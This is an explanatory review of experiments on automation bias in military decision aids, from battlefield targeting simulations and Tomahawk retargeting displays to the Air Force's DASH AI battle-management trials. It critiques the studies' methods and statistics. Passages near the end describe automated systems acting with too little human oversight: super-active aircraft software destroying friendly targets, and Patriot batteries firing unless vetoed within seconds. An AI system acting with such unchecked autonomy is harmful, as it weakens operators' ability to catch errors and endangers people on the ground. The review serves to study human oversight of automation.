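The 2012 experiment gives a better idea of the size of these effects, but only for the single best choice, because it had no information aid. It mainly tested whether a gene helps explain why some people follow wrong advice more than others. The gene affects the balance between dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals in the brain. Parasuraman and colleagues had analysed the DNA of 795 people, from whom they chose 50 whose variants are associated with relatively high dopamine and 50 with the opposite variants. All were aged 18 to 28.

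Participants practised on 20 trials, or 40 if they got fewer than 70 percent right the first time. They then did 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always correct, and 200 with an aid that was correct 80 percent of the time, so each person received wrong advice on 40 trials. The researchers told them beforehand that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

| Condition | Correct, higher-dopamine group | Correct, lower-dopamine group |
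|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always correct | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, correct advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| 80% reliable aid, all trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |

Few of these people followed the aid blindly. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100 percent when the advice was right and zero when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, even the lower-dopamine group rejected it and found the right pairing three times out of four. They also made mistakes on 9 percent of the trials with correct advice, because they either overruled it or ran out of time.

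People without an aid made errors on about 17 percent of trials. When the aid gave wrong advice, the error rate averaged 19 percent across the two groups, so most of those errors might have happened anyway. Compared with having no aid, wrong advice raised the error rate by 7 percentage points in the lower-dopamine group, while the rate in the other group was slightly lower.

Practice is a better explanation for the higher accuracy than wrong advice, which is unlikely to have helped anyone. Everyone did the unaided trials first and had done at least 120 trials before using the imperfect aid. The unaided score therefore probably understates how accurate they could have been without help by the end of the session. Using it as the baseline makes the benefit of correct advice look too large and the harm of wrong advice look too small.

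The reliability at which advice starts to improve accuracy depends heavily on whether practice raised unaided accuracy. With both groups combined, accuracy was about 91 percent with correct advice and 81 percent with wrong advice. Compared with the unaided score of 83 percent, advice would improve accuracy if it were right more than about 23 percent of the time. If practice had raised unaided accuracy to 88 percent, the advice would need to be right about 72 percent of the time. Both figures assume that people would treat a less reliable aid in the same way, which the 2007 results contradict. A second unaided block at the end would have shown whether practice had improved accuracy.

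Even so, the imperfect aid probably helped overall. People scored about 89 percent with the aid and 83 percent without it, while an operator who always obeyed it would have scored 80 percent. Under either assumption about practice, the break-even reliability was also lower than the 83 percent in the icing simulation. In the battlefield task, the map gave people a good way to catch the aid's mistakes.

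### Who checked the advice

Participants could click an "Information" button to see the distances between the recommended enemy unit, the recommended artillery unit and headquarters. They almost never clicked it while the aid was always correct. With the imperfect aid, they seldom clicked it when the advice was correct, but when the advice was wrong, the higher-dopamine group clicked it more than twice as often as the other group. Participants who trusted the aid less tended to check it more (correlation of −0.64).

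If people checked more often when the advice was wrong, they must already have noticed something odd, presumably by comparing the recommendation with the map. In that case, they clicked late in the process, to confirm a suspicion.

The button was also of limited use for finding errors. In the example, a person who doubted the recommendation of E1–A3 and clicked the button would correctly learn that the two units were 10 kilometres apart, but would not see the distances that show E2 is a better target. A low rate of clicking is therefore a poor measure of carelessness in this task, since a careful operator could do better by studying the map.

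Parasuraman and colleagues describe their sample as fairly small and say that other researchers would have to repeat the genetic finding before anyone used it to select operators. The difference between the groups is more useful for deciding whether an aid should inform or advise. The two groups matched each other without an aid and with correct advice, but differed by 11 points when the advice was wrong. A test on a few operators could therefore make an aid look safe or dangerous depending on who took part.

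### How much 18 people can show

The same figures help to judge the 2007 experiment. The test that Parasuraman and colleagues report for the 11-point difference (*F* = 13.28, with 50 people in each group) implies a standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual scores, of about 15 points on wrong-advice trials. Their other tests on the same scores imply at most about 8. The two values cannot both be right, so it makes sense to work with the range.

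For a sample of *N* people whose scores have a standard deviation *s*, the margin of error on the average is roughly

2*s*/√*N*.

With 18 people, the margin is about 4 to 7 points, assuming each person had 40 wrong-advice trials. If each had only ten with a given aid, chance would affect individual scores more, and the margin would grow to about 6 to 9 points.

An experiment with 18 people can detect a drastic fall in accuracy, particularly if each person uses several aids and can be compared with themselves. It could easily have missed a loss of 5 points with the information aid, so "no significant cost" does not rule out a modest one. Nor could it reliably rank the three decision aids by the harm they did when wrong, unless the differences were large.

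### Ten minutes and half an hour

McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2003) asked whether the results would hold when people worked for longer. They compared 10-minute and 30-minute sessions of a simulated battlefield engagement task, measuring stress as well as performance.

Unreliable output reduced accuracy more with decision automation than with information automation, regardless of session length. The result supports the 2007 finding, though it comes from the same laboratory and a similar task. It also suggests that the harm does not depend on fatigue, since it appeared within ten minutes.

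Response times showed a different pattern, with unreliability slowing people more under decision automation than under information automation, but only in the long sessions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply click on whatever the software recommends, because accepting wrong advice takes no longer than accepting correct advice. People who slow down have probably noticed a conflict and are trying to resolve it. The 2012 participants were also slower and less accurate when the advice was wrong.

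Some of the harm may therefore come from operators distrusting the aid. An operator who doubts a recommendation has to work out the problem from the beginning with part of the ten seconds already gone, whereas one who started from a list of distances has already done part of the work. With a limit on decision time, this delay would cause errors, and accuracy alone would not distinguish them from the errors of operators who had believed the aid.

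Participants also reported more stress in the longer sessions with automation. McGarry and colleagues conclude that imperfect decision automation reduces accuracy and raises stress more than information automation does, especially over long periods. The accuracy result supports the first part of that conclusion. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because stress rose in the longer automated sessions in general. Thirty minutes is also short compared with a military watch, so the experiment provides little evidence about stress or speed after several hours.

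### How much advice to allow

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise keeping decision automation at a moderate level, and they base this advice largely on the 2007 experiment. They use "moderate" to mean that the operator takes part in the steps that lead to a decision and also makes the final decision.

The 2007 results do not support this advice well. All three decision aids left the final decision to the operator, and wrong output from any of them reduced accuracy, even from the prioritised list, the most modest of the three. Correct output helped most when the aid gave a single best choice. If the three aids did similar harm when wrong, a designer willing to accept that harm should choose the single recommendation, and one who was not should stay with information automation. The middle options would give up some of the benefit for no extra safety. A moderate level would make sense if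 it reduced the harm, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo themselves take the results to show that the harm occurs at every level from low to high.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman advise designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable decision automation to provide information automation or other tools that let people inspect and analyse the raw data. These other tools could include an aid that recommends a pairing and shows the distances for alternative pairings next to it. Such an aid might keep the speed of a recommendation while avoiding some of the harm from unreliable ones. Rovira later studied related displays in a 2014 surveillance experiment.

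Either remedy works only if the raw data are right. In the simulation, the map stayed correct when the advice was wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues note that a real aid can give bad advice even when its algorithm is perfect, because sensor data are noisy. If a sensor puts an enemy unit in the wrong place, the map, the list of distances and the recommendation will contain the same mistake, so an operator who compares them will find that they agree. The advantage of information automation in these experiments applies to faults that arise after the data come in, such as an error in the calculation or a rule that does not suit the situation.

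The aids were also less accurate than the people they were helping. Working alone, participants in 2012 chose correctly on 83 percent of trials, while the aids in the 2007 experiment were right 80 or 60 percent of the time. Suppose an operator works out every problem independently and makes mistakes unrelated to the aid's. When the two disagree and one of them is right, it would be the operator in about 77 percent of cases with the 60 percent aid, about 55 percent with the 80 percent aid, and about 5 percent with an aid that was right 99 percent of the time. Armed forces would have little reason to field an aid that performed worse than its operators, and with a much better one, an operator who rejected a recommendation after a ten-second look at the map would usually be making a mistake.

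## Redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

In the battlefield simulation, the aid's output contained a mistake. A recommendation can also be wrong when the software works correctly, because the operator has information that the software lacks. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied that situation while designing a display for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect after launch. They asked 64 students to pick a missile for a target that had just appeared, once with a computer's ranking of the missiles and once without it. Half of the students also received intelligence that the ranking did not take into account.

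### A job that nobody had done before

*The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* describes earlier Tomahawks as "fire-and-forget" missiles, whose course nobody could change after launch. The newer Block IV can receive messages in flight, including an order to attack a different target. According to *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018), it reached initial operational capability in September 2004.

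The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike and wanted some of them to circle overhead until a target appeared. Cummings and Guerlain call a target that appears during the strike an emergent target. Their example is a surface-to-air missile launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting.

To hit the launcher, the operator needs a missile with the right warhead and enough fuel to reach it, and has to redirect the missile before the opportunity passes. Most of the missiles already have a planned target, so redirecting one leaves that target with one missile fewer. The operator therefore has to compare the two targets' importance as well as the missiles' capabilities.

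The designers had no experienced operators to watch or interview because the job did not exist yet. They could expect the future operators to be young. *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Control* (Urioste, 2004), an article from the contractor Lockheed Martin, describes them as not long out of high school. It also reports a test at sea in which a destroyer redirected several simulated missiles at the same time.

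### Steps that a recommendation lets people skip

Cummings and Guerlain planned the display with a decision ladder, a type of diagram that Rasmussen introduced in 1976. It maps the steps that a decision requires, whether a person or a computer takes them, and what the decision-maker knows after each one. The steps for gathering information go up the left side of the ladder, the judgement is at the top, and the steps for carrying out the decision go down the right side. For redirecting a Tomahawk, they are roughly these:

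1. Identify the new target.
2. Observe how the missiles and targets are paired.
3. Identify the missiles that could reach the new target.
4. Evaluate these candidates and predict the consequences of using each, as many times as necessary.
5. Settle on a missile.
6. Work out the procedure for redirecting it.
7. Carry out the procedure.

An operator who has taken every step knows by step 5 what the physical constraints are, what the strike would lose by diverting each missile, and how the likely outcome compares with the aim of the strike. But operators can skip steps. If a superior orders the use of a particular missile, for example, the operator can go straight from identifying the target to step 5 without learning any of this.

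Cummings and Guerlain point out that software can create the same shortcut. When a computer recommends a missile, its algorithm still goes through the steps, but it uses only the facts it has. Their examples of facts it might lack are that an intelligence agency expects another target to appear soon and that a missile's communications are getting worse. An operator may consider such facts when comparing the candidate missiles, but may never think of them when only confirming the computer's choice. Cummings and Guerlain therefore expected automation bias to appear when operators confirm a recommendation, because they have to judge it without the knowledge they would have gained from the earlier steps.

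Cummings and Guerlain used the ladder to divide the work between the operator and the software. In step 3, finding the candidates means applying fixed rules about fuel and warheads to every missile. Even at two seconds each, a person would need more than four minutes to check 128 missiles. They proposed at least level 7 automation for this step, so that the software would search and then inform the operator. They proposed much less automation for step 4, because people can disagree about which candidate is best and the answer may depend on facts not included in the algorithm.

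They also argue that automating the search does not take away any knowledge the operator needs later. This is true only if the search is correct, because a faulty filter can leave out the right answer, as in the artillery example.

The ladder shows only what people could skip, so Cummings and Guerlain needed an experiment to find out whether a recommendation actually makes people overlook something.

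### One row of the matrix

They tested a "decision matrix" display, with a row for each missile that could still change course and a column for each target. A shaded cell with a D marks a missile's planned target. A time in brackets means the missile could go to that target instead, and shows how long is left to decide. An empty cell means the missile cannot go to that target.

Cummings and Guerlain give an example with four missiles, eight planned targets and one emergent target. They do not explain the codes, but the letters appear to show the type of warhead (U or S), whether a target is planned or emergent (D or E), and its priority (high, medium or low). The emergent target is T199U-EH, so it seems to need a U warhead and have high priority.

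The row for missile LM033U-DL shows 10:00 in the emergent target's column, so the operator has ten minutes to decide whether to redirect the missile to that target. The flight there would take additional time. The missile's planned target appears to be T112U-DL, which has low priority. The operator could also redirect the missile to either of two other planned targets, with 10:05 to decide for one and 8:15 for the other.

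Further rows count the missiles that each target has and needs. The emergent target needs one and has none, while T112U-DL needs one and has one. Redirecting LM033 would therefore cover a high-priority target at the cost of a low-priority one. On the same reading of the codes, the choice among all four missiles looks like this:

| Missile | Time left to redirect it to the emergent target | Priority of its planned target | Effect on its planned target |
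|---|---|---|---|
| LM033 | 10:00 | Low | Loses its only missile |
| RM034 | 6:00 | High | Has two missiles instead of three |
| RM036 | 9:00 | Medium | Loses its only missile |
| LM037 | Cannot go, probably because of its warhead | Low | None |

The second version of the matrix added a circle next to each of the three candidates. A black circle meant the best fit and a white one a poor fit, with partly filled circles in between. The algorithm that rated the candidates used the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and whether and how long the missile could loiter.

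Suppose the algorithm gives LM033 the black circle because diverting it has the least downside. An intelligence officer then reports that a second launcher will probably appear within the hour, and only LM033 could still be in the air by then. The operator should now keep LM033 in reserve and send RM036. But LM033's circle stays black, because the algorithm cannot account for a target that has not appeared yet.

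This design avoids a weakness of the sensor-to-shooter experiment, in which the decision aids may not have shown all the figures that the information aid did. Cummings and Guerlain compared information automation with decision automation using two versions of the matrix that contained the same times, codes and counts, so any effect of the circles came from the ranking itself.

### Paper, pencils and stopwatches

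The participants were undergraduates at the University of Virginia taking a class on human-machine interfaces. They had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on the symbols and the matrix. Six of the original 70 scored too low on the quiz to continue.

Each of the other 64 students did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without, and the experimenters balanced the order across the group. In each trial, the experimenters described a scenario aloud and projected a map of the missiles and targets at the front of the classroom. The student then circled an answer on a printed matrix while another student timed the decision with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the trial with the ranking included intelligence that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

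To justify using a paper prototype, Cummings and Guerlain cite Walker, Takayama and colleagues (2002), who found that paper and computer prototypes of websites gave similar results in usability tests. A paper sketch can show whether people understand a layout, but it may be a poor guide to how far they would trust a working system. People would probably defer less to a printed circle than to a console that has been right for months. Students of human-machine interfaces may also have been unusually suspicious of computer advice. Both effects would make the experiment understate automation bias. But the students had only 90 minutes of training, so they may have relied on the circles more than a trained sailor would.

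Later work on the Navy's real control system suggests other differences between its operators and the students. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012), in *User-Centered Design*, report that the system's designers interviewed dozens of sailors and found that opinions varied with experience. They also note that operators stand watches and do maintenance, duties that can tire them and that the students did not have. There is still little direct evidence of how much such differences matter, and Resnick Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, describes the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

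### Faster with the circles

Students made decisions significantly faster with the ranking than without it (*F*(1,62) = 37.1, *p* < .001). If the ranking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than 0.1 percent of the time. The ranking accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in decision times that was not due to differences between students (partial eta squared = .374).

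Cummings and Guerlain do not give the average times, but the *F* value implies that the average time saved was about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the individual savings. If the savings followed a bell curve, nearly four in five students were faster with the circles.

Unlike the recommendation in Crocoll and Coury's aircraft task, the ranking saved time compared with information alone, probably because the students had to compare several missiles on several criteria. Saving ten seconds hardly matters to an operator who has ten minutes to redirect LM033, but it matters more when the deadline is 1 minute 25 seconds, as in another cell of the example matrix, or when several targets appear at once.

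The students took about as long when the ranking was wrong as when it was right, whereas wrong advice slowed people down in the 2012 version of the battlefield task. Perhaps many of the students chose the black circle without thinking about the intelligence. But they may have received the intelligence before timing began, in which case they could have allowed for it without taking longer.

### Accuracy with and without the ranking

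The ranking made no significant difference to overall accuracy (*p* = .222). Cummings and Guerlain tested this with McNemar's test, which is suitable for comparing two yes-or-no results from the same people. It ignores the students who were right both times or wrong both times. If *b* students were right only with the ranking and *c* were right only without it, the usual form of the test statistic is

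(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

The larger the statistic, the less likely it is that the difference arose by chance. Suppose 11 students were right only without the ranking and five were right only with it. The statistic would be 25/16, or about 1.6, for a *p*-value of .21. This is close to the reported value, even though six more of the 64 students would have chosen wrongly with the ranking than without it, a loss of 9 percentage points. With one answer per student in each condition, the experiment could easily miss a loss or gain of that size.

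The overall figure also combines 32 trials with a correct ranking and 32 with a wrong one, as if the aid were 50 percent reliable. If a correct ranking raised accuracy by 15 points and a wrong one lowered it by 15, the overall figure would not change.

### Pairs and groups

Cummings and Guerlain's main evidence for automation bias is that students were less accurate when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (*p* = .024). They used McNemar's test for this comparison too, but it does not seem to fit the design here. The test requires paired answers, but by their account each student saw either a correct ranking or a wrong one, so the comparison is between two groups of 32 different people.

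They justify using McNemar's test by saying that the independent and dependent variables each had two possible values. But the test also needs two measurements of the same thing, taken from the same person or from matched people. If the pair were whether the ranking was correct and whether the student's answer was correct, the test would compare the number of students who answered incorrectly when given a correct ranking to the number who answered correctly when given an incorrect one. Those numbers can differ greatly even if the ranking has no effect.

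For example, suppose 28 of the 32 students in each group answered correctly, so a wrong ranking did not reduce accuracy. The test would still compare four students with 28 and give a *p*-value below .001. Cummings and Guerlain do not report the table used in their test, so they may have paired the data another way. Even so, the reported *p*-value is not reliable evidence of a difference between the groups.

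An ordinary chi-squared test, which compares the proportions in two separate groups, would have been suitable. With 28 correct answers in one group and 20 in the other, it would give a *p*-value of about .02. The real difference may have been about that large. Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers in a bar chart. They say students generally chose correctly when the ranking was correct and made more mistakes when it conflicted with other instructions.

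Cummings also reported the experiment in a 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, which describes the grouping differently and so adds to the uncertainty. The analysis of decision times fits the account given here. The 62 in *F*(1,62) is the number of students minus the number of groups, as expected if 64 students, in two groups, each worked with and without the circles.

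### The students who were missing

Even if the difference in accuracy was real, the wrong ranking may not have caused it. The students who saw a wrong ranking also had a harder problem, because they had to combine the intelligence with the matrix. The others could find the answer in the matrix alone. As Cummings and Guerlain describe the experiment, these were the combinations they tested:

| | No conflicting intelligence | Conflicting intelligence |
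|---|---|---|
| No circles | 64 students | No students |
| Circles | 32 students, correct ranking | 32 students, wrong ranking |

The empty cell is the most important comparison group, because without it nobody can tell whether the circles or the harder scenario caused the mistakes. Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment did include such a group.

Cummings and Guerlain also do not report testing whether a wrong ranking was worse than no ranking. They could have partly tested this with McNemar's test, because the 32 students with a wrong ranking had also done a trial without any ranking. That would have been a proper use of the test, though a lower score with the wrong ranking could still have been due to the harder scenario.

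They say that the accuracy results do not establish cause and effect, but suggest that the aid "induces a bias and should be redesigned or not used." *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a later summary by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, is less careful. It cites the 2004 account as evidence of automation bias with an aid that recommended a single course of action. However, the circles ranked three candidates, and the evidence of bias depends on a comparison that did not separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of a harder problem.

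### Two sets of level numbers

Cummings and Guerlain call the matrix without circles level 1 automation and the matrix with circles level 2, but in the 2004 conference paper the same conditions are levels 3 and 4. The higher numbers fit Sheridan and Verplank's scale better, because the matrix without circles narrowed the choice from four missiles to three (level 3), and a black circle suggested one of them (level 4).

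The students had the software's list of candidates and deadlines in every trial, including those that produced the lower numbers. The experiment therefore shows what a ranking adds to information automation, but provides no evidence about how either version compares with raw data.

Other work by the same researchers uses the scale just as loosely. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan assign level 2 to a missile-allocation display that filters information, and level 3 to a more graphical one with a search algorithm. It is therefore safer to compare studies by what was on the screen than by their level numbers alone.

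### Leaving out the ranking

For the next prototype, a working computer simulation, Cummings and Guerlain kept the automated search and dropped the ranking. The software would fill in the cells for every missile that could reach the new target and show the time left to decide, and the operator would choose among the missiles without any circles. They planned to reconsider recommendations after seeing how people made these decisions in the simulator.

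They made this cautious decision because the results were ambiguous, they had no other data about this new kind of task, and an error could send a million-dollar missile to the wrong place. The accuracy results alone would not have justified it. If accuracy was really the same with and without the circles when half of the rankings were wrong, correct rankings must have raised accuracy as much as wrong ones lowered it. Rankings that were right more than half the time would then have improved accuracy as well as saved time.

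But the experiment was too small to establish that break-even point. In the example of 28 and 20 correct answers, accuracy was 25 points higher with a correct ranking than with a wrong one. With that difference, if six more students out of 64 answered incorrectly with the circles than without them, the ranking would have to be right about 88 percent of the time to break even. The designers could not tell whether a real algorithm would meet the break-even rate, because nobody knew how often one would be right in combat.

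Cummings (2006) later warned, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible for what they do. Commanders who can say they only followed the computer's recommendation may redirect missiles with less thought than they gave to strikes that took months to plan. The paper experiment did not measure how responsible the students felt. If the argument is right, it would count against a ranking even when the top choice is correct. It may also count against the matrix, since a commander could blame the software for leaving a missile off the list.

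Later tests used the matrix in a more realistic setting. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a two-screen simulator that combined the matrix with a map, a time bar and a chat window, and reports experiments with 42 Navy participants. *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004) reports a test in which 42 students controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without the matrix, and concludes that the matrix was a useful tool. This conclusion supports the decision to keep the information display, but it does not show whether adding the circles would have made it better or worse.

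## Strike-planning software that proposes a solution

After the paper test, Cummings and Guerlain had operators use the working simulator, which had the decision matrix but no ranking. Cummings describes the simulator's time bar, which showed each missile's launch time, time of impact and remaining fuel on a timeline.

Cummings and colleagues summarise a simulator experiment that tested how many missiles one person could handle in this way. Operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every four minutes under low workload and every two under high workload. With 16 missiles, operators performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation than with 8 or 12, and the time they spent on tasks reached its limit. The drop appeared under both workloads.

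Each combination of missile number and workload has 13 or 14 results, which is consistent with dividing the Navy sample of 42 into three groups of 14 and testing each person under both workloads. If so, the agreement between workloads is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 14 people handled 16 missiles under both workloads.

Every operator had information automation, so the experiment shows roughly how many missiles one person can handle with that kind of aid. A ranking might have raised the limit, since the students in the paper test chose faster with one. But an operator with 16 missiles also has more missiles to monitor, and a ranking would not reduce that work.

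### A solver on request

Planners have a related problem before launch, when they pair missiles on several ships with a list of planned missions. Cummings and colleagues rate two displays for this task at levels 2 and 3. As in the battlefield simulation, the display that automated more of the decision showed less data. Military personnel generally agreed that the level 2 display, which listed the details, gave them too much work, but they felt that the graphical level 3 display left out details they needed to understand the problem.

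StrikeView, a planning tool that grew out of work by Bruni and Cummings, lets planners choose between matching missiles to missions by hand and having a solver fill in a plan. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people use the solver more when they are short of time.

In StrikeView, each missile must have the right navigation equipment and warhead type for its mission. Within these two hard constraints, the planner tries to cover the most important missions, use missiles with a high probability of hitting the target, and favour ships due back in port soon. The solver's plans always met the hard constraints but were usually not the best available, and the researchers told participants this during training.

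The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students. Each planned two strikes, both with more missions than missiles and a five-minute time limit. One scenario was calm. In the other, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities, so the least important missions became the most important, and participants had 90 seconds left to revise their plans.

Planners had twice the odds of making more calls to the solver in the scenario with the reversal (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half of planners would call it at least once in the calm scenario, two-thirds would do so in the scenario with the reversal, with a confidence interval of 54 to 77 percent. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios.

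Boussemart and colleagues attribute the extra calls to time pressure. But the reversal also gave people a second plan to make, which is a reason to call the solver again even with plenty of time. The researchers found no significant difference in calls between the first three and a half minutes of the two scenarios, so it is unlikely that one set of missions was simply harder. A scenario that reversed the priorities and then allowed another five minutes would have separated the effect of time pressure from that of having to plan twice.

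The researchers also looked for changes in strategy by searching the record of mouse actions for three recurring sequences, which covered about 85 percent of all interactions. In the first, the planner browsed the data, evaluated it and selected something. In the second, the planner browsed, selected and made a match by hand. In the third, the planner chose a criterion, called the solver and evaluated its match. None of the three became significantly more or less common.

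This seems inconsistent with the rise in calls, because the last sequence includes a call. Sixteen participants may have been too few to show the change. Or they may have skipped the evaluation after some of the extra calls, which would be a sign of automation bias.

Participants gave very different accounts of how they used the solver. Some refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The prize for the best performer, a $60 gift certificate, may have encouraged this attitude. The researchers had the impression that these people coped worst with the reversal. Several others said afterwards that they should have called the solver when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best performer in the scenario with the reversal trusted the solver, called it after the new orders arrived and then improved its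 plan by reassigning two missiles.

Every participant had the solver available, so there was no information-only group to show whether it improved the plans. The solver also never broke a hard constraint, so there were no wrong-advice trials in the usual sense to show how many mistakes people would have accepted from it. The study does show that people do not automatically use advice they have to ask for, even when it would help.

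### Four aircraft at once

An experiment with uninhabited aircraft did include aids that only inform. In the study by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, one operator supervised four highly autonomous aircraft that had to destroy a set list of targets within a limited time. Some sessions required more replanning than others. The researchers compared four kinds of support, which lecture slides from MIT also describe:

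| Support | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the mission data as text |
| Passive | Showed the data graphically on a timeline |
| Active | Added predictions of overload and recommended ways to relieve it |
| Super active | Acted by itself unless the operator intervened |

Operators' scheduling did not steadily improve with more support. They performed worst with active support, the version that gave recommendations. They did best on several measures with super active support, but the aircraft then mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often.

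Mitchell and colleagues had not expected the recommendations to come last. They think the display of predicted overload overwhelmed operators because it led them to try to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft for the whole mission, when they only needed to sort out the next few minutes.

If that is right, the predictions caused the harm, and they are information rather than advice. The poor result with the active aid therefore shows that an information display can be harmful even when everything on it is correct, which a comparison limited to wrong-advice trials would miss. It does not show that advising is worse than informing, because the aid added predictions and recommendations together. Separating their effects would require testing a version with predictions but no recommendations. Later studies of uninhabited vehicles do vary information and advice separately.

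The aircraft also lost time waiting for their operator, mostly because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed attention. Mitchell and colleagues consider this kind of delay hard to eliminate and expect it to limit how many vehicles one person can supervise, much as the Tomahawk operators reached a limit at 16 missiles.

The mistakes under super active support resemble accidents in 2003, when Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operators veto the decision within about 15 seconds. According to Cummings and colleagues, crews typically left it in this mode, and 15 seconds was too short to deal with false targets or to check properly whether an aircraft was friendly. In both cases the software does more than advise, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

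### Matching weapons to targets in Las Vegas

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run trials in Las Vegas of AI tools for battle decisions. It calls the trials the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week trial, programmers from several companies write software alongside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons in an air battle. The Air Force then compares how crews perform in simulated battles with and without the software.

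In the first trial, the software proposed actions such as refuelling a friendly unit or striking a hostile one. Crews made decisions seven times as fast with the software, according to an Air Force press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people working without it, with a similar error rate.

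Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the crews went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. As in the 2012 battlefield experiment, practice may therefore have improved the results with AI. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew seven times as fast, but it could hide a modest loss of accuracy.

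The July 2025 trial used almost the same task as the sensor-to-shooter simulation. The software had to find the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that battle managers received a ranked list to choose from, often with reasons for the ranking. This is decision automation, at the same level as the prioritised list that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested. But the problem was much larger, because one target might need two weapons on different aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them, and the options included ships, Army missile batteries and satellites.

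Officials agree that the software was fast but give different figures for its speed. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that it generated options in roughly eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for the operators, making it 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that its recommendations came 16 times as fast. One battle manager said the whole process had taken about ten minutes without AI. The figures probably measure different things. The eight seconds can only cover generating the options, which a crew still has to read and judge before anyone fires.

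Judging the solutions could take a long time. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An operator who spent two seconds on each solution would need ten minutes per problem, as long as the process had taken by hand. In practice, the crew can only look at the top of the list and has to trust the ranking for the rest.

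There were also many bad options for the ranking to place lower. Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one company could have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent with a single change. At 70 percent, about 90 out of 300 solutions would be invalid.

Claude gave The War Zone the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that might look suitable until someone considers that the sky is cloudy. In this example, the software did not account for the weather, just as the Tomahawk ranking did not reflect the latest intelligence.

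### Ninety-seven percent against forty-eight

In September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had to produce whole courses of action, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's proposals were valid, compared with 48 percent of the human crews'. The crews took around 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

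The comparison favoured the software, as the Air Force compared the best of several tools with the crews in general. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports further caveats from Ohlund. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software were given about 20 pages of new documents. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them, whereas the crews had to work from memory under time pressure.

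Even so, an operator has less reason to overrule a tool like this than to overrule the 2007 battlefield aids. Operators who disagreed with those aids were often right. But if the software is right 97 percent of the time and the operator 48 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, the operator will be right in only about 3 percent of their disagreements.

Operators can be useful if they recognise the few bad plans, even if they could not write better ones. Someone who needs 19 minutes to make a plan may still see at a glance that a proposed one includes a closed airfield. The DASH results give the share of proposals that were valid, but not the share of invalid ones that crews caught. An experiment on advice would need to measure the share caught, because a tool with 97 percent validity could still be dangerous if nobody notices the other 3 percent.

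DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes how the Air Force linked several tools in May 2026. One identified and categorised objects, another matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third proposed courses of action. One battle manager said that a single task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that they could now complete five or six in that time.

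A chain of programs also passes mistakes along. If three programs were each right 90 percent of the time, independently, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. If the first program labels a civilian aircraft as hostile, the other two may work correctly and propose a well-planned attack on it. The operator would find nothing wrong with the plan itself and would have to check the sensor data to see the error.

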